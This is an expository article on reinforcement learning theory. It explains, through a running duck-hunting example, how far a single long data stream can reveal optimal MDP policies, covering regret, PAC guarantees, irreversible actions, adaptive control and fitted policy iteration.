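# Learning optimal policies for Markov decision processes from a single stream of data

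## Learning a decision rule from one stream of data

A wildlife agency counts one population of ducks every spring and then sets the hunting rule for the year. After thirty years it has thirty counts, each of which depends on the rules of earlier years, and no second population on which it could have tried other rules. In a clinical trial with 500 patients, by contrast, each patient goes through a course of treatment decisions, no patient's outcome affects another's, and the investigators can average over 500 separate histories. Both the agency and the investigators want a rule that picks an action for each situation and does well over the long run. Researchers in statistics, control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions) study how much the agency can learn about the best rule from its one history, and what it has to assume.

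The usual model for both cases is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward at each step, and a transition law, which gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) separates two assumptions in this model. The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the reward and next state don't depend on the earlier history. The stationarity assumption is that the probabilities of rewards and next states are the same at every step. If both hold, some policy that uses only the current state, and applies the same rule at every step, does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history. With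 finitely many states, the policy to learn is then a table with one entry per state.

### A two-state example

Suppose the duck population is either high or low, and each year the agency either opens or closes the hunting season. The reward is the year's harvest as a fraction of a full harvest.

| Population | Season | Harvest | Chance of a high population next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Open | 1 | 3/4 |
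| High | Closed | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Open | 0.2 | 0 |
| Low | Closed | 0 | 1/4 |

One policy, the cautious policy, opens the season when the population is high and closes it when the population is low. There are two common ways to score it.

The first is the discounted value, the expected sum of all future rewards, with each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the cautious policy has a value of 5.91 from a high start and 4.09 from a low one. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it sets the time scale over which future rewards still count. Here it is ten years. The best policy can depend on γ. When γ is below 4/7, the agency should hunt in low years too, instead of following the cautious policy, because a one-in-four chance of recovery is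 then worth less than a harvest of 0.2 now.

The second score is the gain, the long-run average reward per step. Under the cautious policy, the population leaves either state with probability 1/4 each year, so it spends half its years in the high state and the gain is 0.5, the highest any policy can achieve. Under a policy that always opens the season, the population eventually stays in the low state for good, and the gain is 0.2.

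Unlike the gain, the bias accounts for a good or bad start. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the optimal bias of a state as the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the optimal discounted value minus g/(1 − γ), where g is the optimal gain. For the high state this difference is 5.91 − 5 = 0.91 at γ = 0.9, then 50.99 − 50 = 0.99 at γ = 0.99, and 1 in the limit. For the low state the limit is −1. The bias span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias, here 2, so a high start gives a one-time advantage of two full harvests over a low start.

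Travel time between states also matters, and Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced the diameter to measure it in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. The diameter is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each journey. With an open season the ducks go from high to low in four years on average, and with a closed season they return in four, so the diameter is 4. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the bias span never exceeds the diameter. In *REGAL* (2012), Bartlett and Tewari proved a sharper bound, the one-way diameter, which counts only journeys to the state with the highest bias.

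*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) gives the standard classes of MDPs, which are based on how freely the system can move between states. In an ergodic MDP, every policy reaches every state from every other. The duck example is not ergodic, because the population cannot return to the high state if the season is always open. It is communicating, which means that for each pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. The example would become ergodic if, whatever the agency did, a few birds flew in from elsewhere every year and a hard winter could strike every year. A weakly communicating MDP has a communicating part and may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Suppose that habitat loss eventually pushes a high population down under any policy, and that a low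 population never recovers. The high state is then transient, the low state forms the communicating part by itself, and the best gain is 0.2 from either starting state.

In all these classes, the optimal gain is the same from every state (*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, 2026). This matters to an agency managing a single population, because it cannot choose the starting state or reset the population to it. As long as the MDP is weakly communicating, an early mistake reduces the total harvest by only a finite amount and does not lower the best attainable long-run average. A system with irreversible actions may fall outside these classes.

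### Many short runs or one long run

Statisticians have written extensively about dynamic treatment regimes, which are sequences of treatment rules for patients. In *Note on Thompson sampling for large decision problems*, Hu, Laber and colleagues (2019) observe that almost all of this work assumes independent, identically distributed replicates of the decision process over a fixed number of stages. They instead study a problem with a single stream of data and no end date.

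The trial's investigators average over patients at a given stage, while the agency averages over years along one history. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls a reward process ergodic when these two averages agree, but they can differ. Under a perverse policy that closes the season when the population is high and opens it when the population is low, a population that starts high stays high and yields nothing, while one that starts low stays low and yields 0.2 every year. Across a thousand populations, half starting in each state, the average harvest is 0.1 every year, but each population's own average over time is either 0 or 0.2.

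The quantity that has to grow is the number of runs, n, with replicates and the length of the run, T, with a single stream. *Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-Horizon Settings* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) constructs confidence intervals for a policy's discounted value that become valid as either n or T goes to infinity. Its two motivating data sets are near the two extremes. The Framingham heart study has over two thousand patients, and the other data set has eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Some older methods, which reweight each history by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, need n to grow and become less stable as the histories get longer. They are therefore of little use with six patients, and even less with a single duck population.

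The data also differ in who chose the actions. In a trial, the investigators usually randomise them. In an old record, officials chose them for their own reasons, and the policy they followed, called the behaviour policy, may be very different from the one the analyst wants to assess. A learner that chooses actions as the data arrive has to balance learning about the system against collecting reward. A bad treatment for one patient doesn't affect the other 499, whereas a bad hunting rule affects the only population there is and changes the state from which next year's decision starts.

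Finally, a trial gets a fresh start with every new patient. Theorists often make a stronger assumption, that the learner has a generative model, which lets it draw a next state from any state and action on request. The agency has neither. If the population is low and the agency wants to observe again how an open season affects a high population, it has to close the season and wait an average of four years for the population to recover.

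### What stands in for replication

If the transition law could change freely from year to year, the agency would have only one observation of each year's law. Suppose it opens the season on a high population in year 17 and the population is still high in year 18. That observation is consistent with a survival chance of 0.2 or 0.9, and later observations don't help because each later year has its own unknown law. With 500 patients, the law may differ from stage to stage because each stage has up to 500 observations. Hu and colleagues note that their stream has a single observation per time point, so no one can in general estimate a separate, unrestricted law for each date.

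So the first condition is that the law stays fixed over time, though an algorithm can still learn, more slowly, if the law changes a few times. Jaksch and colleagues also treated an MDP that changes up to ℓ times. They showed that the total reward their algorithm loses over T steps grows at most as ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3), compared with √T for a fixed law.

Whether the transition probabilities stay fixed also depends on the choice of state. If the state omits relevant history, they can appear to change over time even when the underlying process does not. Shi gives an example from the diabetes records, divided into hourly steps. Two statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that one, two or three hours of history were enough for the state, but neither rejected four. On held-out patients, a policy learned from a one-hour state had an estimated return of −90.8, compared with −52.6 for one learned from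 a four-hour state (zero would mean perfect glucose control).

The second condition is that states recur or, failing that, share a model. A process with only two states revisits each one easily. An agency that records the exact number of ducks and ponds will never see the same state twice, so it can learn about one year from another only through parameters common to both. In the mallard model of Hu and colleagues, for example, the same two unknown coefficients govern the number of ponds in every year. When a shared model replaces recurrence, the conclusions depend on how accurate the model is.

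The third condition is that all relevant actions keep being tried. Hu and colleagues require that, after any history, every action that some candidate policy would take has a positive probability. In the example, an agency that never closes the season in a low year never sees a recovery. It records a harvest of 0.2 year after year, and even a thousand more such years would not reveal the 0.5 it could have had. A single closed season would not be enough either, because the population stays low three times out of four.

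### Repeated visits as independent draws

When a chain keeps returning to a state, one stream contains something very close to replicates. Suppose the agency follows the cautious policy for sixteen years and records the population as high (H) or low (L):

H H H L L L H H L L L L H H H H

The years are plainly dependent, since high years tend to follow high years. But pick out the high years whose successor is on record, namely years 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 13, 14 and 15, and write down what came next:

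H, H, L, H, L, H, H, H

These are draws from one distribution, 3/4 high and 1/4 low, and they are independent. The agency might as well have taken separate high populations and watched each of them for one year. (Two lows in eight happens to match the true chance exactly.)

The reason is the strong Markov property. The fourth visit to the high state comes in year 7. Its date is random, but the agency can identify it from the record up to that year. Probabilists call such a date a stopping time. The ordinary Markov property applies at fixed dates, and the strong version extends it to stopping times. Given the history up to the visit, the next state therefore follows the one-step transition probabilities from the high state. That history includes the first three successors, H, H and L, so the fourth has the same 3/4 chance of being high whatever they were. The same argument applies at every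 later visit, so the successors are independent. If the policy randomises, the argument applies to each pair of state and action.

In *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026) state the result for a chain with a single recurrent class, a set of states to which the chain keeps returning. If the chain stops returning to a state, the record contains no further draws from it. If the season were always open, for example, the record would contain a short run of high years and then no more.

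The number of visits to a state in a record of fixed length is random and depends on the draws, which can bias the estimated probabilities. Suppose a three-year record starts with a high population. With probability 1/4 the population drops in the second year, and the record has only one high year with a known successor, which is low. Otherwise it has two such years, and the first has a high successor. The share of high successors then averages 21/32, or about 0.66, although the true chance is 0.75, because an early drop reduces the number of high years counted and so gets too much weight.

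Lee and colleagues handle this by fixing in advance how many successors to use from each state, with an error bound that still holds if the stream ends early. They also prove a sufficient stream length, which grows with the time the chain takes to visit every state and with the number of visits wanted per state divided by the share of time spent in the rarest state. For the cautious policy, with 50 visits to each state and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 7,800 years, while a rough direct calculation for this chain gives 140 years. The formula has to cover every chain with the same few summary numbers, so it is not a forecast of how long an agency would need.

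### Four kinds of guarantee

The weakest guarantee in common use is consistency, which means that the value of the estimated policy converges to the optimal value as the stream grows. A convergence rate also bounds how fast this happens. For instance, Hu and colleagues show that under their parametric model, the gap in discounted value at time t shrinks at least as fast as √(log t / t), up to a constant. They call this gap regret, though most of the literature uses that word for a running total.

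Regret in that cumulative sense is the reward lost during learning, including through exploratory mistakes, compared with an optimal policy. Tuynman and colleagues mention two versions. One compares the learner's total reward over T steps with T times the optimal gain, and the other compares it with what an optimal policy would have earned from the same start. The two versions differ by at most the bias span. In the duck example, even the optimal policy earns one harvest less than T/2 from a low start.

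In policy identification, the learner needs a rule for choosing actions, a rule for ending data collection, and a final recommendation, which must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) describes this problem for a single stream. The learner starts in any state, never resets, and must return a policy whose gain is within ε of the best from every starting state. It must decide when to stop using only the observed data.

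None of these implies another. Consistency, for example, does not guarantee low regret. If the agency tosses a coin every year to decide whether to open the season, it keeps sampling all four rows of the table, so its estimates converge, and so does the policy it would recommend. But its average harvest stays at 0.3, and it keeps losing 0.2 a year.

If the system restarts, it is easy to use a low-regret learner to identify a good policy. Chen and colleagues argue that one can run the learner for K episodes, then pick one of the K policies it used, uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of that policy equals the average regret per episode, so it goes to zero if total regret grows more slowly than K. This works because the regret in each episode is the shortfall in the policy's full value from a fresh start.

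One stream offers no such measurement. Tuynman and colleagues explain that the average reward under a policy approaches its gain at a speed that depends on the system and can be arbitrarily slow. If an open season in the duck example ended a high population with probability 1/1000 instead of 1/4, the cautious policy would have a gain of 0.996, and the always-open policy would still have a gain of 0.2. Starting from a high population, however, the always-open policy would harvest 96.2 on average in its first century, compared with 99.6 for a century at the optimal gain. Its regret would make it look nearly optimal, and the agency would have to know the 1/1000 probability already to know how long to wait before trusting that impression.

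The reverse step also fails, because a learner that stops with an ε-optimal policy and follows it forever may lose up to ε in reward per step, so its regret can grow in proportion to time. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, worked out these relations for systems that restart after each episode. In that setting, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds the number of episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε below optimal. A learner can meet this guarantee and still be ε/2 below optimal in every episode. Small regret does not prevent a learner from making the worst possible mistake infinitely often.

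They also proved that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and sublinear expected regret on every problem, even when the problem is a choice between two slot machines. A learner that tries the apparently worse machine only finitely often has some chance of abandoning the better one, after which its regret grows by a fixed amount per play.

Dann and colleagues proposed a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of mistakes at every accuracy level at once. With high probability, an algorithm that meets it converges to an optimal policy and has regret of order √T over T episodes, whereas an ordinary PAC bound guarantees only T^(2/3). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, uses uniform-PAC to connect the PAC and regret traditions. At most N(ε, δ) episodes are more than ε worse than optimal, and adding up the loss from such episodes over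 all levels gives the regret. The bound counts episodes that each begin with a fresh start, but the agency's thirty years are a single episode.

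## Two examples in which one stream cannot reveal the best policy

Even if the duck agency counted forever, it might never learn the best policy from its record. This can happen if the agency can take the decisive action only once, or if it stops trying the action it is wrong about.

### An action that cannot be undone

Suppose the agency can permanently flood its marsh by building a dam. If it leaves the marsh alone, the harvest is 0.5 every year, which is the cautious policy's average. From the flood onwards, the harvest is 1 every year in world A, where the ducks thrive on the reservoir, and 0 every year in world B, where they leave. The agency doesn't know which world it is in.

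Until the agency floods the marsh, the record is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ... in both worlds. The probability p that it ever floods the marsh is therefore the same in both, whether it waits a century or tosses a coin every spring.

| Long-run average harvest | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agency that floods with probability p | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 − 0.5p |
| Expected loss per year | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.5p |

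The two losses add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more, and no learner can guarantee a smaller loss than that. Tossing a coin once and flooding on heads gives a loss of exactly 0.25 in both worlds. If the agency thought world A more likely, flooding would be the better bet, but that opinion would have to come from outside the stream, since waiting would not change it.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give a harsher example with no safe action. From the starting state, one action leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads permanently to a state that gives 0. The two worlds differ in which action leads to which state, so every policy loses at least 0.5 per step in one of them. They explain that the learner visits the starting state only once, so it has no opportunity to learn the right action there. They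 also show that if every candidate model is weakly communicating, there is a policy whose average regret goes to zero in all of them. This policy reruns a known algorithm in blocks of doubling length, each starting in the state where the previous one ended.

Neither world in the dam example is weakly communicating. The agency can keep the marsh forever, so the marsh is not a state that every policy eventually leaves, and no policy leads from the reservoir back to the marsh. An MDP is multichain if, under some policy, the system can settle permanently into different sets of states. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain. One of their examples is a machine that goes down a steep slope and can't climb back up.

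### When one trial is not enough

So far, the agency learns which world it is in from a single flood, but too late to help. Now suppose that flooding succeeds with probability 0.6 in world A and 0.4 in world B. A success yields a reward of 1 a year forever, and a failure yields nothing. On average, flooding yields 0.1 a year more than leaving the marsh alone in world A, and 0.1 less in world B.

The natural guess is world A after a success and world B after a failure. This guess is wrong with probability 0.4 in either world, and no other rule has a lower worst-case probability of error. Suppose we guess world A with probability a after a success and probability b after a failure. We are then wrong with probability 1 − 0.6a − 0.4b in world A and 0.4a + 0.6b in world B. These two probabilities sum to 1 − 0.2(a − b), which is at least 0.8 because a − b is at most 1, so at least one of them is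 0.4 or more.

Observing the reservoir for more years doesn't help. After a success the record is 1, 1, 1 in both worlds, so however long the run, the agency has only one draw of the event it is unsure about. Replicates would make an error unlikely. If the agency flooded 101 separate marshes, a majority vote would pick the wrong world with probability about 0.02. With 500, as in the clinical trial, the probability would be less than one in 100,000.

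### Learning for this marsh or for the next one

After the flood, the agency has no decision left to make about its marsh, so what it has learned is useful only to others. In the first version of the example, where the outcome is certain in each world, a ministry with a thousand similar marshes should flood one of them straight away. At worst it loses 0.5 a year on that marsh, and at best it can flood the rest too and gain 0.5 a year on all thousand. An agency with one marsh faces the same uncertainty but must risk its only marsh to resolve it.

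The algorithm of Yu and Heidt is better suited to the ministry. It needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It uses this knowledge to find the sets of states in which the system can circulate forever. It then learns the best gain within each set and, in parallel, whether to stay in a set or exit towards another. Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the estimated gains converge to the optimal gain from every starting state, and that after some finite time the policy is optimal from every starting state.

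In the dam example, the two sets are the marsh and the reservoir, so the algorithm only has to compare 0.5 with 1 or with 0, but it needs observations from the reservoir to do so. Yu and Heidt allow the data to come from a simulator or from several trajectories, and point out that a single trajectory may not reach every relevant part of a multichain system. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) provides a first analysis of another family of methods for multichain MDPs. These methods improve a policy by making small adjustments to its action probabilities.

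### Ways around irreversible actions

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, most theorists assume that the learner can recover from any error. Others give the learner enough knowledge at the start to avoid disaster, and a few let it ask for help.

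Another option is to keep the irreversible action and change the definition of regret. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* gives bounds for γ-regret, which compares each reward with (1 − γ) times the best discounted value from the learner's present state. These bounds don't require a communicating system. In world B, an agency that floods in the first year has a γ-regret of 0.5 for that year and zero for every later year, because nothing better is possible on the reservoir. But its reward is 0.5 lower every year than that of an agency that left the marsh alone. Plaut and colleagues object that by this kind of standard a learner that has entered Hell counts as successful. γ-regret is a reasonable measure of how well the agency manages what it has left, but the agency can't use it to decide whether to build the dam.

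Plaut and colleagues propose a learner that never resets and may never see the same state twice. When it meets a state unlike any it has seen before, it asks a mentor, who shows what they would do there. In familiar states, it relies on what it has already learned. Its average regret, compared with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. Progress can be very slow if it takes many numbers to describe a state. The bound on total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) with one number and as T^(21/22) with ten.

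The agency would need a mentor who knows how reservoirs affect ducks, presumably from seeing other marshes flooded. The mentor's experience would then supply the missing replicates. The learner is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor, so the guarantee holds even if the mentor is wrong about the dam.

### A greedy learner that stops testing its own error

An agency can also miss the best policy when every action is reversible. Suppose it puts out either old or new nest boxes each spring, and a year counts as 1 if ducks use them and 0 if they don't. The agency knows that the old boxes (action 1) succeed with probability 0.5. It has two candidate models for the new boxes (action 2), which succeed with probability 0.7 under the true model and 0.3 under the false one. The agency is greedy. Each year it adopts the model that makes its record most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate,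 and takes the best action under that model.

Suppose the agency tries the new boxes in the first year and they fail. A failure has probability 0.3 under the true model and 0.7 under the false one, so the agency adopts the false model and goes back to the old boxes. Each year with the old boxes multiplies the likelihood of both models by 0.5, so the ratio of 7 to 3 in favor of the false model never changes. The agency loses 0.2 a year, and nothing in its record looks wrong, because the old boxes do exactly as well as both models predict.

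If the agency tries the new boxes whenever the models are tied, it gives them up permanently as soon as their failures outnumber their successes, which can happen even after an early success. With a success probability of 0.7, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Greedy learning is therefore not consistent here, even though the agency has only two models and one of them is exactly right.

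The agency would eventually correct the opposite mistake. If the false model were true, early luck might keep the agency using the new boxes, but failures would then accumulate until it changed its mind. Too much optimism about an action can be corrected because the agency keeps collecting evidence about it, which it stops doing when it is too pessimistic.

### Three results from adaptive control

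Control theorists call this method certainty equivalence, because the controller acts as though its current estimate were certainly correct. Mandl (1974) analysed it for a finite chain with an unknown parameter in *Estimation and control in Markov chains*. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) restate his theorem in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. The theorem assumes that any two candidate models give different next-state probabilities for every state and every action. Under this identifiability condition, the estimates converge to the true model and the long-run average reward is optimal.

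The nest-box example fits this form if the next state records whether ducks used the boxes. It violates the condition because both models give the old boxes the same success probability, 0.5. If the false model gave them 0.4 instead, the condition would hold, and each year with the old boxes would provide a little evidence about which model is true. After one failure of the new boxes, the agency would then need between 41 and 53 years on average to return to the true model.

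Mandl's condition is hard to meet. If the agency treats each row of its transition table as a separate unknown, two models can differ in one row and agree in all the others, and the condition fails. The condition can hold only if the rows share parameters in a way that makes every action informative about every possible error.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied what happens without it. They assumed a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one, and attached a fixed policy to each. The controller always follows the policy attached to its maximum-likelihood estimate. They proved that the estimate converges to a model whose transition probabilities match the true ones under that model's attached policy. The limit model is therefore right about the actions the controller ends up taking, but may be wrong about all others. The false model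 of the nest boxes is such a limit.

The probabilities can match in every state only if the chain keeps returning to every state, so the result doesn't help with the dam. *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1982) extended the analysis to countably many states and a compact set of parameters, including the case where the true parameter lies outside the set.

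Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a remedy. Write J(θ) for the best gain possible under model θ, and suppose greedy estimation settles on a model θ′. The controller then follows a policy that earns J(θ′) under θ′. Since θ′ is right about the actions taken, the policy also earns J(θ′) under the true model, so J(θ′) can't exceed the true optimum. In the nest-box example, J(θ′) is 0.5 and the true optimum is 0.7. Maximum likelihood can therefore get stuck on a model that underestimates the best gain, but never on one that overestimates it.

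Kumar and Becker added a bias in the other direction. In one version, their estimate is the model that maximises

(likelihood of the record) × J(θ)^α(t),

where the weight α(t) grows without limit but α(t)/t goes to zero. Because the weight grows more slowly than t, the data still force the limit model to be right about the actions taken. Because it grows without limit, J of the limit model is at least the true optimum. It is also at most the true optimum, by the earlier argument, so the two are equal and the limiting policy is optimal. The theorem assumes that the true model is in the candidate set. Convergence is in an averaged sense, so the controller may still experiment now and then, but in a vanishing share of the steps.

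With α(t) = ln t, an agency whose new boxes failed in year 1 tries them again in year 13, when the bias first outweighs that failure. If failures outnumber successes by two, it waits until year 154; the waits get longer but always end. If the new boxes are the bad ones, the agency tries them only seven or eight times, on average, in the first thousand years.

Kumar and Lin (1982), in *Optimal adaptive controllers for unknown Markov chains*, studied chains for which the controller knows only which transitions are impossible. Milito (1985), in *Adaptive Control of Markov Chains*, combined estimation and control in one objective and proved optimal long-run performance for a finite set of models. When a strong identifiability condition holds, the probability of a wrong action under Milito's method falls geometrically with time.

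These results don't bound how much reward the controller loses while learning. Mete and colleagues proved that a version of Kumar and Becker's method, an early form of what is now called optimism, has regret of order log T. They assume that the MDP is ergodic and that the controller knows which transitions are impossible and has a lower bound on the probabilities of the rest. The weight must also exceed a threshold that depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, and an agency would rarely know that gap. The bound doesn't cover the duck example, which is not ergodic.

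*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bias to programs that learn a neural-network simulator of a game and then train a policy inside it. They point out that learning the simulator and the policy separately is a form of certainty equivalence. Adding a term that biases the simulated transitions towards higher rewards raised one program's mean score on a set of Atari games from 97% to 153% of the human level. However, these games restart, so a bad experiment can ruin at most one game.

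### States that may be out of reach

A bias towards promising models can also fail. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) studies systems whose list of states includes some that they can never reach. Such lists are common. For example, in a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination can't arise from any permitted start. An optimistic algorithm assumes states it has never visited give the maximum reward, so it keeps trying to reach them, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

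Their algorithm, TUCRL, stops treating a jump to unvisited states as possible once it has tried an action in a given state more than about √(t/SA) times without seeing one, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. This threshold rises with t, so the algorithm sometimes treats such a jump as possible again. Its regret is of order √T, with constants that depend mainly on the communicating part of the system, and it does not need to know the bias span in advance.

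Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as an algorithm for any finite MDP, but their theorem requires that the system be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The dam example violates this condition, so the theorem solves the problem of unreachable states but not that of irreversible actions.

They also proved that uncertainty about which states are reachable unavoidably limits what an algorithm can guarantee. In their example, one action moves the system from state x to a better state y with probability ε. If ε is positive, this action is optimal and the gain is 1. If ε is zero, the other action is optimal and the gain is 1/2. No algorithm can both keep its regret growing only logarithmically when ε is zero and bring its average loss below 1/6 within a time polynomial in 1/ε whenever ε is positive. When ε is zero, each trial of the uncertain action adds 1/2 to the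 regret, so a learner that keeps its regret near ln T can try that action only about 28 times in a million steps. If ε is 1/1000, there is a 0.97 probability that all 28 trials will fail and the learner will go on earning half of what it could.

TUCRL keeps checking, which leads to regret of order √T. For communicating systems with known states and actions, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) determines the exact constant in front of log T and lists removing the communicating assumption as an open problem.

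## Learning from one long recorded trajectory

Suppose the duck agency tosses a coin every spring to decide whether to open the season, and after many years an analyst receives the record. The analyst cannot influence the data, so doesn't have to plan experiments or risk losing harvests. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, describe the same situation in industry, where engineers record a plant under its existing controller and later use the recording to design a better one.

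The coin is a good behaviour policy for this purpose. The population stays in its current state with probability 7/8 each year, so it is high half the time, and each of the four combinations of population and season makes up a quarter of the record. After 10,000 years the analyst has about 2,500 observed next states for each combination. These are independent draws, so the estimate of the 3/4 chance of staying high has a standard error of about 0.009.

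If the state is the exact number of ducks and ponds, no state recurs, so the analyst has to fit functions to data from similar years. The dependence between those years then matters.

### What dependence costs

Take a stationary sequence, one whose distribution is the same at every step, and suppose that values k steps apart have correlation ρ^k. The variance of the average of n values is then close to

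(σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

where σ² is the variance of a single value. With ρ = 0.9 the last factor is 19, so 10,000 steps estimate the mean about as well as 526 independent draws. Statisticians call 526 the effective sample size. For the coin-tossing agency ρ is 0.75 and the factor is 7, so thirty years of counts estimate the share of high years about as well as five independent draws. Under the perverse policy that never leaves its starting state, the correlation is 1 at every lag, and any number of years is worth one draw.

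Correlation concerns one quantity at a time, but proofs about fitted functions require the whole future to be nearly independent of the distant past, a property called mixing. Antos and colleagues use a version called β-mixing. Knowing the history up to now can change the probability of events that depend only on what happens m or more steps from now. The coefficient β_m is the largest such change, averaged over histories. For the duck population under the coin, it is ½ × 0.75^m, which is 0.375 after one year, 0.028 after ten and 0.0016 after twenty. Mixing is exponential when β_m falls at least as fast as a decaying exponential in some positive power of m.

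To use this property, Antos and colleagues cut the record into blocks of equal length and keep every second one. The gaps between the kept blocks make them almost independent. With blocks of 50 years, a 10,000-year duck record leaves 100 blocks, and treating them as independent adds less than 0.0001 to the probability that the guarantee fails. But the error bound uses the number of blocks as the sample size, which is 100 here, although the record's effective sample size is about 1,400. If β_m fell only as a power of m, the blocks would have to be much longer, and the bound would shrink only with the logarithm of the record's length.

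### Fitted policy iteration

The algorithm of Antos and colleagues works with action values. The action value Q(x, a) of a policy is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state x and following the policy from then on. The analyst chooses a class of candidate functions for Q, starts with any one of them, and repeats two steps on the same record:

1. Take the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state.
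2. Estimate the action values of that policy from the record.

In the duck example with γ = 0.9, suppose the first policy always opens the season. Its values are 4.46 from a high start and 2 from a low one. Closing the season once in a low year and always opening it afterward raises the value from a low start to 2.35, so the next greedy policy is the cautious one. The following round leaves this policy unchanged because it is optimal. The agency never followed either policy, but its record contains all the transitions needed to evaluate both.

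Step 2 is the hard one. The action values of a policy π satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(x, a) = expected reward + γ × expected Q(next state, action of π there).

The Bellman residual is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and it is zero everywhere only for the true action values. The average squared residual is therefore a natural criterion for choosing among candidates, but computing it requires an expectation over next states, and the record shows only one next state per step. Squaring the observed difference instead gives, on average, the squared residual plus the variance of the observed right-hand side. This variance depends on the candidate and is smaller for flat functions.

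More data does not remove the resulting error. For the cautious policy, the true values are 5.91 and 4.09, a gap of 1.82. Even with an infinite record from the coin-tossing agency, minimising the squared observed differences gives 5.30 and 4.70, a gap of 0.60.

The textbook remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action, which would require the agency to live through the same year twice. Antos and colleagues instead introduce a second function, h, from the same class. For each candidate Q they compute

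average of [(Q − target)² − (h − target)²], with target = reward + γ × Q(next state, action of π there),

and weight each step by one over the probability with which the behaviour policy chose its action. They choose h to make this expression as large as possible and Q to make the result as small as possible. Both squares contain the same unwanted variance, so it cancels. In the duck example the method recovers 5.91 and 4.09. When the candidates are linear in their parameters, it gives the same answer as an older method, least-squares policy iteration.

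Their theorem assumes that the states in the record are stationary and mix exponentially, that the behaviour policy gives every action at least some fixed positive probability in every state, and that the record covers the states other policies would visit. A constant C measures this coverage by comparing how often any sequence of policies could visit a state with how often that state appears in the record. Under the coin, no policy can visit a state more than twice as often as it appears in the record. If the agency had closed the season only one year in ten, the population would be high in a tenth of the recorded years, and a policy that kept it high would visit that state ten times as often. Noise in the transitions helps because it prevents any policy from reliably steering the system into states that are rare in the record.

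Under these conditions, with high probability, the policy after K rounds has an error of at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² × [√C × (E + (L/N)^(1/4)) + γ^(K/2) × R],

where N is the length of the record and R the largest expected reward. The error is a root-mean-square gap between the optimal action values and those of the learned policy. E measures how badly the candidate class fits. It is zero for a table, but with a poor class it stays positive however long the record is. L collects the speed of mixing, the richness of the class, the confidence level and some logarithms. Reusing one record in every round adds only a term of order log K to L.

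Because of the fourth root, halving that part of the bound takes sixteen times as much data. Antos and colleagues think this rate comes from their proof and that a square root could be proved, with a slightly larger multiple of E. The constants are a bigger problem than the rate. With γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 180, and with values capped at 10, L is above 300 million for the ducks. The guaranteed error therefore falls below one harvest only after more than 10^17 years, although simple counting does well within a few thousand. The theorem shows that one path is enough in principle for a continuous state space, and how the error scales, but an agency can't use it to decide how long to collect data.

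### Evaluating a policy the agency never followed

An analyst may want only the value of a particular policy, but reweighting whole histories is useless for this with a single record. For the cautious policy, the weight doubles every year the coin flip selects the action the policy would have taken, and drops to zero the first time it doesn't. After thirty years, only about one history in a billion has a nonzero weight, so the agency's single history almost certainly has a weight of zero.

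Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that when the transition law may change over time, this problem can make every regular estimator fail unless the new policy is close enough to the behaviour policy, relative to the discount factor. A regular estimator is one whose behaviour does not jump under undetectably small changes to the system. When the law stays fixed, a single trajectory is enough to evaluate the new policy.

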